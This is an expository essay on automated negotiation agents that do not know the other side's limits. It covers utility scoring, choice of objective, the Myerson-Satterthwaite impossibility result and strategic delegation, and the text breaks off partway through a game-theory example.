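# Goals, limits and oversight for automated negotiators that do not know the other side's position

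## Negotiating on someone's behalf when the other side's limits are hidden

Automated negotiation is the use of software to reach agreements with other parties on a price, a delivery date, contract terms, or anything else that needs both sides' consent. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 1980s. For most of that time, the software exchanged formal messages with other programs or with volunteers in experiments, and people rarely relied on it for their own deals. That has begun to change with language models, which take instructions and negotiate in ordinary English.

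The *agent* is the software that negotiates, and the *principal* is the person or organization it negotiates for. A person who does the same job, such as an estate agent, is a human agent. The *counterpart* is the other side, whether a person or another program. Negotiation is difficult largely because neither side knows what the other would settle for.

### One bicycle, two limits

Suppose a principal would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle. That is her reservation price, the simplest case of a *reservation value*, meaning the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. The seller also has a reservation price, say $60, but the buyer's agent does not know it.

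A party's *surplus* is how much better a deal is for it than no deal. At a price of $75, the buyer's surplus is $25 and the seller's is $15. They could agree on any price between their limits of $60 and $100. Changing the price within that range shifts money from one to the other, but the total surplus stays at $40. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes the general case, in which each side has a region of agreements it would accept and negotiation is a joint search for a point where the regions overlap. If they do not overlap, no deal is possible. An agent has therefore done its job if it returns without a bicycle because the seller's limit is actually $120.

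Negotiation follows a *protocol*, the rules on who may propose what and when. In one common protocol, the two sides take turns, and at each turn an agent can make an offer, accept the last one or leave. Jennings and colleagues point out that a proposer learns very little from a bare refusal. The proposer learns more about the other side's limits from a counter-offer, or from a comment such as "the price is fine but the date is too late". For the same reason, a seller hoping for a high price may prefer to reveal little.

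Game theorists call this *incomplete information*, meaning that at least one party does not know the other's preferences or reservation value. *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus's review of agents that had bargained with people, describes one standard way to handle it: assume that the counterpart belongs to one of several *types*. A type is a set of private facts about a party, here just the seller's lowest price. The agent gives each type a starting probability, called a *prior*, and revises these probabilities as the seller responds.

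Suppose a buyer's agent believes the seller's lowest acceptable price is $60 with probability 0.5, $80 with probability 0.3, and $120 with probability 0.2. It offers $70 and the seller refuses. A seller with a limit of $80 or $120 would always refuse that offer. Assume that half of sellers with a $60 limit would also refuse, holding out for more. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of refusal at that limit, which gives 0.25, 0.3, and 0.2, then divides each result by their sum, 0.75. The probability of a $60 limit falls to one third, and that of an $80 limit rises to 0.4. The probability of a $120 limit, which would make a deal impossible, rises from 0.2 to about 0.27.

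The agent's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that half of the $60 sellers hold out, and the agent needs some basis for that figure. It is hard to estimate for people, who often depart from the strategies that theory predicts. The conclusion also depends on the list of types. Lin and Kraus say that one of their own agents, the QOAgent, which updated its beliefs in this way after each action, was weak because it could only choose among types that its designers had listed. If the seller's true limit is $95, an agent that considers only $60, $80 and $120 will never find it.

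### Scoring a deal with several parts

Most deals involve more than a price. The buyer may also care about when she can collect the bicycle and whether a lock comes with it. Researchers call these the *issues* of the negotiation, and they need a way to put a single number on a whole package. The usual tool is a linear additive utility function, which *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, sets out with one weight per issue:

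U(deal) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v scores what the deal gives on one issue, from 0 to 1 in this example. Each w is the weight of that issue, meaning its relative importance to the principal, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the buyer's score for price falls in a straight line from 1 at $60 to 0 at $100. Collecting today scores 1 and collecting next week scores 0. A lock scores 1 if the seller includes it. Two possible deals then compare as follows.

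| Issue | Buyer's weight | $70, next week, no lock | $80, today, with lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Collection day | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lock | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The more expensive deal is clearly better for her. Her reservation value is now a score too. If the $100 limit she named was for a bicycle she could ride home today, with a lock included, that package scores 0.40, and any deal with a lower score is worse than no deal. Her surplus is 0.05 on the first deal and 0.30 on the second. For a bicycle without a lock that she can't have until next week, the most she should pay is about $73.

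Suppose the seller gives price a weight of 0.9, and gives 0.05 each to handing the bicycle over later and keeping the lock. His price score rises from 0 at $60 to 1 at $100. The first deal gives him 0.325 and the second 0.45, so both sides prefer the second. But the buyer's agent cannot see his weights, so it has to infer from his offers that he cares little about the lock and a lot about ten dollars.

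Additivity is a strong assumption because it requires that the choice on one issue not affect the value of any other, as *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) makes explicit. The formula does not fit a buyer who needs the lock only if she collects the bicycle today, because she would then leave it at a station on the way home.

### Where representation fails

The agent's *objective* is the quantity or instruction it pursues. Whatever the objective, a principal can end up badly represented because the objective misstates her wishes, because the agent does not pursue it, or because hidden information blocks a good deal even though both agents act well.

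In the bicycle example, the buyer can easily misstate what she wants. If she tells the agent only to buy as cheaply as possible and to pay no more than $100, it may well follow those instructions exactly and accept $90 for a bicycle without a lock that she can collect next week. On her own weights, that deal scores 0.15, far below the 0.40 at which she would walk away. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 economic study of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues traced such errors to two causes. The principal may be unable to state her preferences fully or consistently, and the agent may misread what she does state. The researchers expect more errors where preferences have many dimensions. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and small errors in reporting them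 can add up.

Kasbah, an online marketplace at the MIT Media Laboratory, let users create agents to buy and sell for them. At a symposium in October 1996, participants received 50 units of play money and set a maximum price for each buying agent they created. The agents had no figure for their owner's total funds, and some participants bought more than they could pay for. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* reports several explanations, including that participants misunderstood the agents' tactics or assumed credit was available. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues saw the underlying problem as the gap between an owner's funds and what the owner's agents could offer.

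The first Kasbah prototype also shows an agent falling short of a clear objective. Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, defined a selling agent's goal as the highest possible price, down to a floor that the user set. The agent followed a fixed schedule that lowered its asking price from the desired price to the floor by a deadline. In the published log, an agent selling an ace of spades rejects an offer of 81 because its schedule still has the asking price at 83. Nineteen seconds later, it sells the card for 79 to the same buyer, whose ceiling was 110. Users noticed similar lapses and were disappointed when agents took the first acceptable offer although a better one was available. In the October version, a selling agent asked the most promising buyer for its current price and offered to sell at that price if it was higher than the agent's own asking price.

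Two units of play money is a trivial amount, but the cause is important. The schedule was a proxy for the objective and sometimes conflicted with it. With Kasbah, anyone could find the fault by reading the rule. A language model has no such rule to read, so researchers have to watch how it bargains.

Hidden information can prevent a good deal even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that, in the example with three types of seller, the buyer's agent starts with a single final offer, which the seller can only accept or refuse. If the seller accepts any price at or above his limit, an offer of $60 succeeds half the time and gives the buyer a surplus of $40 when it does, an average of $20. An offer of $80 succeeds 80% of the time but gives a surplus of only $20, an average of $16. An agent that seeks the highest average surplus should therefore offer $60. But in 30% of cases the seller's limit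 is $80, so he refuses and there is no sale, even though a price of $90 would have left both sides better off.

Allowing more rounds helps less than one might hope, because if the agent is known to raise its offer after a refusal, a seller with a limit of $60 also has a reason to refuse. Shahidi and colleagues make the same point about whole markets, where adopting agents can be sensible for each consumer and firm while the overall result remains poor. They list asymmetric information among the conditions that make this a particular concern.

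These failures can look the same to the principal, because each may leave her without a bicycle. She would also have no bicycle if the seller's limit had been $120 and no deal was possible. The failures need different remedies, though. Better questions about her wishes would have prevented the $90 purchase, but they would not have helped with the seller whose limit was $80.

### From price schedules to ordinary language

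*Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, dates interest in autonomous negotiators to the work of Smith and Sycara at the beginning of the 1980s. Kraus and Lehmann built Diplomat, one of the first agents to negotiate with people. It could play only the board game Diplomacy, where players can break their promises. Diplomat estimated whether rivals would keep their word, and most of the human players could not tell which player was the program.

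Kasbah was an early attempt to let the general public delegate negotiation to software agents. In a six-hour trial in October 1996, 171 participants created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals. Users chose how quickly their agents gave ground. For mugs, as expected, the faster-conceding "anxious" buying agents made deals more often than the "frugal" ones (90% against 65%) but paid more on average (about $45 against $25). For most other goods, surprisingly, the frugal agents made deals more often. One likely reason is that users changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, which comes close to haggling by hand. Chavez and colleagues had simplified the agents after early testers seemed uneasy about delegating to something complex and hard to predict. They concluded that user trust, more than AI technology, limited how sophisticated such agents could be.

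Research then moved towards competition between programs, mainly at the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), each contest specifies a set of issues and gives every agent private, fixed preferences over them. The agents meet in round-robin tournaments, and the organisers measure both each agent's average utility and the sum of the two sides' utilities. The margins can be tiny. The agent described in *ChargingBoul* (2025) came second on individual utility by 0.001 points in the 2022 league, where each session ran for 50 rounds of alternating bids.

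These tournaments gave the field a much-needed way to compare agents. However, the organisers give each agent its preferences as a finished utility function, so the objective cannot misstate what a principal wants. A high score therefore doesn't measure how well an agent would perform with an objective that did.

Tests against people gave more mixed results. Lin and Kraus report that AutONA, an agent for bargaining over price and quantity, was not aggressive enough and left many negotiations incomplete. None of the agents they reviewed played game-theoretic equilibrium strategies. In some earlier experiments, an agent that played them kept repeating the same offer, which frustrated the people facing it, and talks often ended without agreement.

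In their 2017 paper *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked why truly autonomous negotiators were still so rare outside the laboratory. Part of their answer was that research had split into separate lines, so the field had the relevant abilities, "just not all at the same time". Trading bots ran without human help but followed simple rules. Competition agents made their own judgements about opponents but used preferences that somebody else supplied. Negotiation support systems worked closely with their users, who still made most of the decisions.

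Baarslag and colleagues named three obstacles. The first was representing the user's preferences and the deal accurately. Users are often unwilling or unable to answer long series of questions, and someone must also describe the deal correctly. A description simple enough for a lay user may lead the agent to misjudge an offer, while a faithful one can become so complex that even scoring a single proposal is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The second was the lack of a long-term perspective. Most research looked at single encounters, although delegation is most useful when similar negotiations recur, and over weeks or months a user's preferences can drift away from the ones the agent recorded. The third was user trust. People hesitate to hand over control to an agent whose reasoning they cannot follow, yet a counterpart can exploit an agent whose behavior it can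 predict. Baarslag and colleagues proposed making the possible consequences clear to the user while leaving the agent free to be unpredictable towards the other side. They also held the user responsible for what the agent should achieve and the principles it should follow.

The three obstacles mostly concern the agent's relationship with its own principal. They do not include the counterpart's hidden limits, on which the field had spent so much effort.

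Language models have most visibly changed how people instruct automated negotiators. Most of the agents that Lin and Kraus reviewed used structured or semi-structured messages, and a Kasbah user had to choose between a linear, a quadratic and a cubic price curve. Users disliked this even in 1996. Chavez and Maes observed that people tell an estate agent that the house is taking too long to sell, and let her adjust the price. A language model can take that kind of instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment that began in December 2025, its model Claude interviewed employees about their belongings, and AI models then represented both buyers and sellers in an office marketplace. But an instruction such as "find me a decent bike for under $100" doesn't specify how to weigh one term of the deal against another, so the model has to guess what a lock or a week's delay is worth to the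 user.

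## What the agent should maximise when it does not know the counterpart's limits

Suppose the bicycle buyer has told her agent exactly what every possible package is worth to her. The agent still has to decide how much risk of losing the bicycle to accept for a chance at a better price, and it cannot work that out from her scores for finished deals. Each offer is a gamble because the agent does not know the seller's limit, so its objective has to rank gambles as well as deals.

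The agent could pursue at least five objectives. *Deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. *Expected surplus* is the principal's average surplus, weighting each type of counterpart by its probability and counting no deal as zero. *Joint surplus* adds the counterpart's surplus to the principal's. *Worst-case surplus* is the principal's surplus against the least favourable counterpart the agent might face. Regret is the difference between the most the principal could have gained if her agent had known the counterpart's limit and what she actually gains. Under *minimax regret*, the agent chooses the offer whose largest possible regret is smallest.

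### One final offer

Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer. The seller's cost, which is also his reservation price, is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer's agent makes one final offer, p, and the seller accepts if it covers his cost. He therefore accepts with probability p/100, and the buyer then gains 100 − p:

expected surplus = (100 − p) × p/100

The best offer is $50, which succeeds half the time and earns $25 on average. Offers of $40 and $60 both earn $24. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's objective in the same way and splits it into the probability of a deal and the average surplus when there is one. A higher offer raises the probability and lowers the surplus. Every seller in the example has a cost below $100, so an agent that offers $50 loses half of the worthwhile trades.

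An agent that maximises its deal rate offers $100, which every seller accepts, and the buyer gains nothing. The agent stops at $100 only because no seller's cost is higher. If some sellers had a cost of $120, it would need a separate rule to keep it from paying that much. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rule into the payoffs by assigning minus infinity to any deal beyond a party's reservation price.

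An agent that maximises joint surplus also offers $100. A sale creates a surplus of $100 minus the seller's cost, whatever the price, so the agent can increase the total only by losing fewer trades. An offer of $100 creates $50 on average, all of it for the seller, whereas an offer of $50 creates $37.50, of which the buyer gets $25. Joint surplus is a sensible measure for a marketplace designer who answers to both sides, but a buyer whose agent maximises it loses the $25 she would have averaged by offering $50. Still, a principal can sometimes gain by giving her agent a goal other than her own.

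Maximising worst-case surplus does not help the agent choose among offers up to $100. Any of them could leave the buyer with no surplus, either because the seller's cost is higher than the offer or because the offer equals the buyer's own value.

Minimax regret does give an answer, which is to offer $50. With that offer, the agent could overpay by at most $50, if the seller's cost is zero, or miss a gain of almost $50, if his cost is just above the offer. Any other offer would make one of these possible losses larger. Maximising expected surplus also leads to an offer of $50, but minimax regret uses only the range of possible costs, not their probabilities.

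The two objectives lead to different offers when one seller cost is much more likely than the other. Suppose the seller's cost is $20 with probability 0.1 and $80 with probability 0.9. The agent only needs to compare offers of $20 and $80, since anything in between pays the $20 seller more without getting the $80 seller to accept.

| | Offer of $20 | Offer of $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 10% | 100% |
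| Buyer's expected surplus | $8 | $20 |
| Average joint surplus | $8 | $26 |
| Buyer's worst-case surplus | $0 | $20 |
| Buyer's largest regret | $20 | $60 |

Only minimax regret favors $20. An agent that follows it accepts a 90% chance of no deal to avoid a 10% chance of overpaying by $60. The agent could reduce its largest average regret to $15 by choosing at random, offering $20 three times in four, but the buyer's expected surplus would still be only $11. Either approach is hard to defend if the agent has any confidence in the probabilities. Oddly, worst-case surplus, the other cautious objective, favors the higher offer. A principal who asks for a "careful" agent could therefore mean one that avoids ending up with nothing or one that avoids missing a bargain.

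Expected surplus seems the best default of the five. It counts only the principal's gains and already accounts for what she loses if a deal fails, so she does not have to state separately how tough the agent should be. Binmore and Vulkan (1997), in *Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation*, argue that an agent should optimise on behalf of the person whose place it takes, and that users should therefore tell their own agent the truth. Users find this hard to accept. Those of an electronic marketplace at MIT consistently lied to their agents, hoping to get more by appearing tougher. In the example above, a buyer who claims that the item is worth only $80 gets an agent that offers $40. The agent already bids well below the value it is given, so understating that value makes the bid too low and reduces her true expected surplus from $25 to $24.

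### When to judge an offer

An offer can look right when the agent makes it and wrong once the agent learns more. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people's welfare is evaluated and in whether their incentives to misreport what they know are taken into account. *Ex ante* evaluation comes before the parties know even their own types, *interim* evaluation when each knows only its own type, and *ex post* evaluation when all the types are known.

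A company that sets up one purchasing agent for thousands of future orders, before it knows what each will be worth, is at the ex ante stage. The buyer who values an item at $100 but does not know the seller's cost is at the interim stage. Ex post, once that cost is known, her agent's offer of $50 nearly always looks like a mistake. If the seller's cost was $30, the agent overpaid by $20, and if it was $70, the agent missed a gain of $30. But no other offer had a higher expected surplus given what the agent knew at the time. Ex post evaluation is therefore a poor way to judge the agent, though it is useful for measuring how much the parties lost because of hidden information.

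Ex ante and interim evaluation agree when the agent only makes offers. A buyer with value v who faces the same sellers does best to offer v/2. An agent that makes the best offer at every value also does best on average. The two evaluations can conflict when both sides settle the rules of trade in advance, as a company and its regular supplier might before their agents start dealing.

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers an object worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each side's two values are equally likely and independent of the other side's. Trade is worthwhile unless the object is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, if trade is worthwhile, proposes the midpoint as the price. A seller who honestly reports a value of $0 gets $10 from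 a $20 buyer and $50 from a $100 buyer, an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80 instead, he loses the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45, so he lies and the plan fails.

To give both sides a reason to be honest, the mediator has to cancel some worthwhile trades. Among rules that treat the two sides alike, the one that loses the fewest lets a $0 seller and a $20 buyer trade at $20 with probability 5/6, and an $80 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $80 with the same probability. A $0 seller and a $100 buyer always trade at $50. Averaged over his possible values, the seller's expected gain is $16.67, but he gains nothing if his value is $80.

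Another rule cuts the probability from 5/6 to 1/2 and moves those prices to $0 and $100. The $80 seller now expects $5, while the $0 seller's expectation drops from $33.33 to $25, so the average falls from $16.67 to $15. A seller who doesn't yet know his value should vote for the rule with the higher average, but once he learns that his value is $80, he should vote against it. Both rules are efficient at the interim stage, meaning that no other rule that gives traders no reason to lie would be better for every type.

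A company can therefore get more from an agreement on bargaining rules if it signs before it knows what it will want. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), a survey of the field, describes a procedure by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieves every worthwhile trade without outside money. Some parties would rather not take part once they know what a trade is worth to them, so the procedure works only if they cannot withdraw. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how this timing of commitment interacts with private information. Most software agents now bargain with strangers, so they usually face the harder case, in which all parties already know their own limits and any of them can leave.

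### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

In Myerson's example the mediator had to give up good trades. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this is unavoidable in a broad class of negotiations. The theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each side knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a range in which every value has positive probability density. The two sides' ranges overlap, both sides are risk-neutral (they care only about their average gain), and no outsider contributes money.

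Under those conditions, suppose that each side bargains in its own interest, using the best strategy against the other's, and that participation is voluntary, so neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part. Then no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof starts by reducing all procedures to one kind, in which both sides report their values honestly. In any equilibrium of a negotiation, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a broker asks both sides for their values in confidence and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original negotiation, which contradicts the equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium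 with the broker, and it leads to the same results as the original negotiation. Economists call this the revelation principle.

The next step is to calculate how much each buyer and seller must gain for honest reporting to be worthwhile. A buyer who values the object at $80 could report $79. She would get the object as often as a $79 buyer and make the same average payment, but she would value it $1 more each time she got it. Telling the truth must leave her at least as well off as reporting $79 would. As a buyer's value rises, her expected gain must therefore grow at a rate equal to her probability of getting the object. Likewise, as a seller's cost falls, his expected gain must grow at a rate equal to his probability of selling. Adding up these increases, starting from the buyer with the lowest value or the seller with the highest cost, gives the smallest expected gain that each type of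 buyer or seller must receive.

Finally, one compares that bill with the money available. Put both values on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If all worthwhile trades go through, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, so she must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers must also gain 1/6 on average. The bill comes to 1/3, but the gains from trade average only 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a general formula for the shortfall, which is also the smallest subsidy that would make full efficiency possible:

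∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt

F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, F₂(t) is the same probability for the buyer's value, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. The integral is positive whenever the ranges overlap. With uniform values it equals 1/6, consistent with the direct count.

The theorem depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then achieves every worthwhile trade, and neither side has a reason to lie. But the theorem holds again if the values in between have any probability density, however small. The problem also eases as the number of traders grows. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, auctions become more efficient as more buyers and sellers take part, so an agent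 that can choose among thirty similar bicycles faces a milder problem than one that wants a particular bicycle. Theorists are still extending the analysis to packages. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who negotiate over two assets, each with three private numbers instead of one.

How much do the parties have to lose? Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed a procedure in which the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. In the version that splits the difference, they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise not at all. Economists call this a double auction. With values uniform between 0 and 1, it has an equilibrium in which a seller with value c and a buyer with value v name these prices, at least wherever a trade is possible:

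seller's price = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's price = 2v/3 + 1/12

The seller exaggerates his cost and the buyer understates her value, so they trade only if her value v exceeds his cost c by at least 1/4. On a scale from $0 to $100, a buyer with a value of $70 bids $55. A seller with a cost of $40 asks for about $51.67, and they trade at about $53.33. A seller with a cost of $50 asks for about $58.33, which is more than the buyer bids, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20.

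Trade happens with probability 9/32, and when it does, the gap between the parties' values averages 1/2, so the expected gains are 9/64, or about 0.141. If every worthwhile trade happened, the expected gains would be 1/6, or about 0.167. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure does better with uniform values. Roughly 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains because the failed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

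A final offer from the buyer produces slightly smaller total gains on average. If her value is also uniform between 0 and 1 and she offers half of it, the expected gains are 1/8, or 8/64. But she keeps two thirds of them, an average of 0.083, compared with 0.070 in the double auction. An agent that maximises her expected surplus would therefore choose the final offer if it could, even though the total is smaller.

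A failed deal therefore does not by itself show that the agent is faulty, even if both limits are later revealed and overlap. In the double auction with uniform values, failures are to be expected when the gap is $10 or $20, but a failure with a gap of $60 would need an explanation. A high success rate can also be a warning sign, because the only final offer that every seller accepts in the earlier example gives away the buyer's whole surplus. Recent tests of language models, such as Zhang and colleagues', therefore score surplus as well as the deal rate.

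### Objections to expected surplus

Expected surplus depends on a prior over the counterpart's limit, and the agent may have no good basis for one. Binmore and Vulkan regard learning the distribution of counterparts' limits as a major task for an agent, to be done by observing its own opponents and other negotiations, but in their analysis they assume that everyone already knows the distribution. The evidence is often weak, since even a recorded sale shows only that the seller's limit was no higher than the price.

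A poor prior can be expensive. Suppose the agent believes that costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, but they are actually spread evenly from $40 to $100. Its offer of $50 earns about $8.33 on average, while an offer of $70 would have earned $15. An agent with the wrong range makes the same mistake under minimax regret, which needs no probabilities but still depends on the range. Minimax regret leads to an offer of $50 when the range is $0 to $100 and $70 when it is $40 to $100, the same offers that maximise expected surplus if every cost in the range is equally likely.

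The prior often doesn't have to be precise, either. When the seller's cost was either $20 or $80, the low offer had a higher expected surplus only if the probability of a $20 seller was above one quarter. An agent whose estimate is 0.1 can be wrong by a factor of two and still make the right offer. A sensible agent would check how much its probabilities have to change before its choice does, and treat the choice as shaky only if a small change is enough. Minimax regret is more useful in those cases, provided that the principal minds missing a bargain more than losing a deal.

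Even with an accurate prior over limits, the agent would not know how the counterpart bargains. Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, found uncountably many equilibria of the double auction with uniform values, with efficiencies that range from the best possible down to zero. In the worst case, every seller asks for 1 and every buyer bids 0, so nobody trades, and neither side can gain by changing its price alone. People seem to do better. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, the subjects captured a large part of the gains, and their behavior roughly matched the equilibrium with the straight-line formulas given above. But two programs from different developers may not settle on the same equilibrium, so an agent needs beliefs about strategies as well as limits.

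The principal may also be averse to risk. Someone who needs a bicycle to get to work on Monday would give up some average surplus for a better chance of having one. The agent can account for this by averaging a score that rises more slowly as the surplus grows, instead of averaging dollars. Suppose the buyer's satisfaction is the square root of her surplus. In the example with costs from $0 to $100, the agent then maximises (p/100) × √(100 − p), which gives an offer of about $67 instead of $50. The chance of a deal rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the average surplus falls from $25 to about $22. A company that makes thousands of small purchases has much less reason to make this trade, since its gains and losses largely average out.

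Risk aversion also weakens the theorem about failed deals. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that each side's utility is the value of the object plus money, and shows that two parties can trade efficiently if their utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information. A later version adds that sufficiently strong risk aversion or wealth effects (changes in what a person would pay as she becomes richer or poorer) also make efficient trade possible. In the final-offer example, too, a more risk-averse buyer bids closer to her full value and loses fewer trades. How many real negotiations meet these conditions is an empirical question, and the uniform, risk-neutral figures are best read as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

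Future dealings cause the most trouble for an agent that treats each negotiation separately. Suppose the buyer needs one item now and an identical one next month from the same seller, whose cost stays the same. If the agent maximises expected surplus each time and takes every reply at face value, it first offers $50. If the seller refuses, the agent concludes that the cost is between $50 and $100 and offers $75 next month. If the seller accepts, the agent offers $50 again.

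A seller who understands this pattern and has a cost of $40 gains $10 twice by accepting, or $35 once by refusing and waiting. He refuses, as does every seller with a cost between $25 and $50. The share of sellers who accept the first offer drops from a half to a quarter, and the buyer's expected surplus over the two months is $37.50. It would be $50 if the agent could convince sellers that it would offer $50 both times whatever they did. The agent should therefore choose a policy that maximises expected surplus over the whole series of deals, instead of choosing the best offer afresh each month.

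That remedy works only if the seller believes the agent will stick to its policy. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* analyzes bargainers who cannot commit to walking away. They need not abandon a worthwhile deal for good, but their missing information delays agreement. The larger the gains they expect, the sooner they settle. The waste from delay grows as each side becomes less certain of the other's preferences.

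Goodwill is easier to handle. If each completed deal brings the buyer $20 in future business with the seller, the agent should add that to her surplus, which raises its best single offer from $50 to $60. But she has to tell the agent about the $20, because nothing in the current negotiation would reveal it.

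## Whether the agent's goal should match its principal's

The natural argument for giving an agent exactly its principal's goal runs as follows:

1. The principal prefers some outcomes to others.
2. An agent gets her the best outcomes if it pursues the same preferences.
3. The agent's goal should therefore be identical to hers.

We still assume that the bicycle buyer can state her preferences exactly. An agent that shares those preferences serves her best as long as the seller acts the same way whatever the agent's goal is. The seller did so when the agent made one final offer, because he only compared the price with his cost. But if the seller knows the agent's goal and adjusts to it, an agent that shares her preferences may not serve her best.

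### When a tougher goal pays

A buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle, and the seller would accept $60. The seller knows the buyer's limit and makes a single final offer. An agent that shares her goal would accept any price up to $100, so the seller asks for $100 and she gains nothing. If she instead gives her agent the goal of someone who values the bicycle at $70, and the seller can see this, he asks for $70 and she gains $30. She does better because her agent would turn down deals that she would take herself.

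Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. They say a common theme in the later literature is that a principal often gains from an agent that is less desperate to reach agreement.

Vickers brought the idea into the study of competing firms in 1985. In 1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, by Fershtman and Judd, and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, by Sklivas, analyzed how owners choose to reward the managers who compete on their behalf. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every unit the two firms sell. Each owner cares only about profit but can pay her manager according to either profit or sales revenue. The table shows one owner's profit.

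| | Rival's manager pursues profit | Rival's manager pursues sales |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager pursues profit | $1,111 | $711 |
| Own manager pursues sales | $1,244 | $800 |

A manager paid on sales ignores costs and produces more. The rival's manager expects this and cuts output to support the price. Each owner therefore earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other owner does, but when both do it, each earns $800 instead of $1,111.

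Fershtman and Judd found that this kind of distortion occurs when firms choose quantities, and that uncertainty about costs makes it smaller. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, the distortion reverses, and owners want softer managers because a firm that keeps its prices high encourages its rival to do the same. A tough goal helps only if the counterpart responds to toughness by giving way.

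The counterpart must also be able to see or infer the goal. If one owner secretly pays her manager on sales, the rival still expects a profit-seeking manager and doesn't cut its output. Her manager then produces too much, and her profit falls from $1,111 to $1,011. Owners would therefore quietly go back to rewarding profit, and rivals have no reason to expect anything else.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts cannot change the equilibrium outcomes of such games if two conditions hold and are common knowledge. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail. When they do, contract terms that a principal includes only to motivate her agent or share risk with it may also make it a credibly tough bargainer.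 *Unobserved Delegation*, another economic analysis, also describes cases in which hidden delegation helps. The benefit depends partly on whether the parties meet repeatedly and how likely the counterpart is to discover the arrangement.

In an ordinary online negotiation, a software agent's goal is usually close to hidden, because the counterpart reads the agent's messages but not its instructions. Telling the agent to be ruthless can then help only by changing how it bargains.

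Finally, the principal has to be committed to the agent's goal. If the seller holds out for $80 and the agent walks away, the buyer would want to step in and pay the $80. A seller who expects this has no reason to settle for $70. The power to overrule an agent is a valuable safeguard, but it removes much of the advantage of giving the agent a tougher goal than the principal's own.

### When both sides choose tough agents

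The seller can do the same. If he uses an agent that treats the bicycle as worth $90 to him, the agents' limits of $70 and $90 no longer overlap, so there is no sale and the parties lose a surplus of $40. Hadfield and Koh see a particular danger with AI agents because a principal can, in theory, choose their preferences freely, whereas human agents already have their own. They describe a game in which principals first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain, and warn that it could become a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus.

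In a small version of the game, two sides have 100 to divide, and each principal chooses a soft or a hard agent. A soft agent wants an equal split but would rather take 30 than have no deal. A hard agent treats anything below 70 as worse than no deal. The table shows what one side receives.

| | Other agent soft | Other agent hard |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent soft | 50 | 30 |
| Own agent hard | 70 | 0 |

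Unlike the owners in the previous example, these principals have no choice that is always best. Each wants a hard agent if the other's is soft and a soft agent if the other's is hard. Game theorists call this game Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent is hard and the other soft. No value is lost in either, but each principal prefers the one in which her own agent is hard. If one principal could visibly commit first, she would choose a hard agent, and the other would do best to choose a soft one. When they choose at the same time, they have no way to tell which of them should yield.

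There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the other agent is hard with probability h, the expected results are:

soft agent: 50(1 − h) + 30h = 50 − 20h

hard agent: 70(1 − h)

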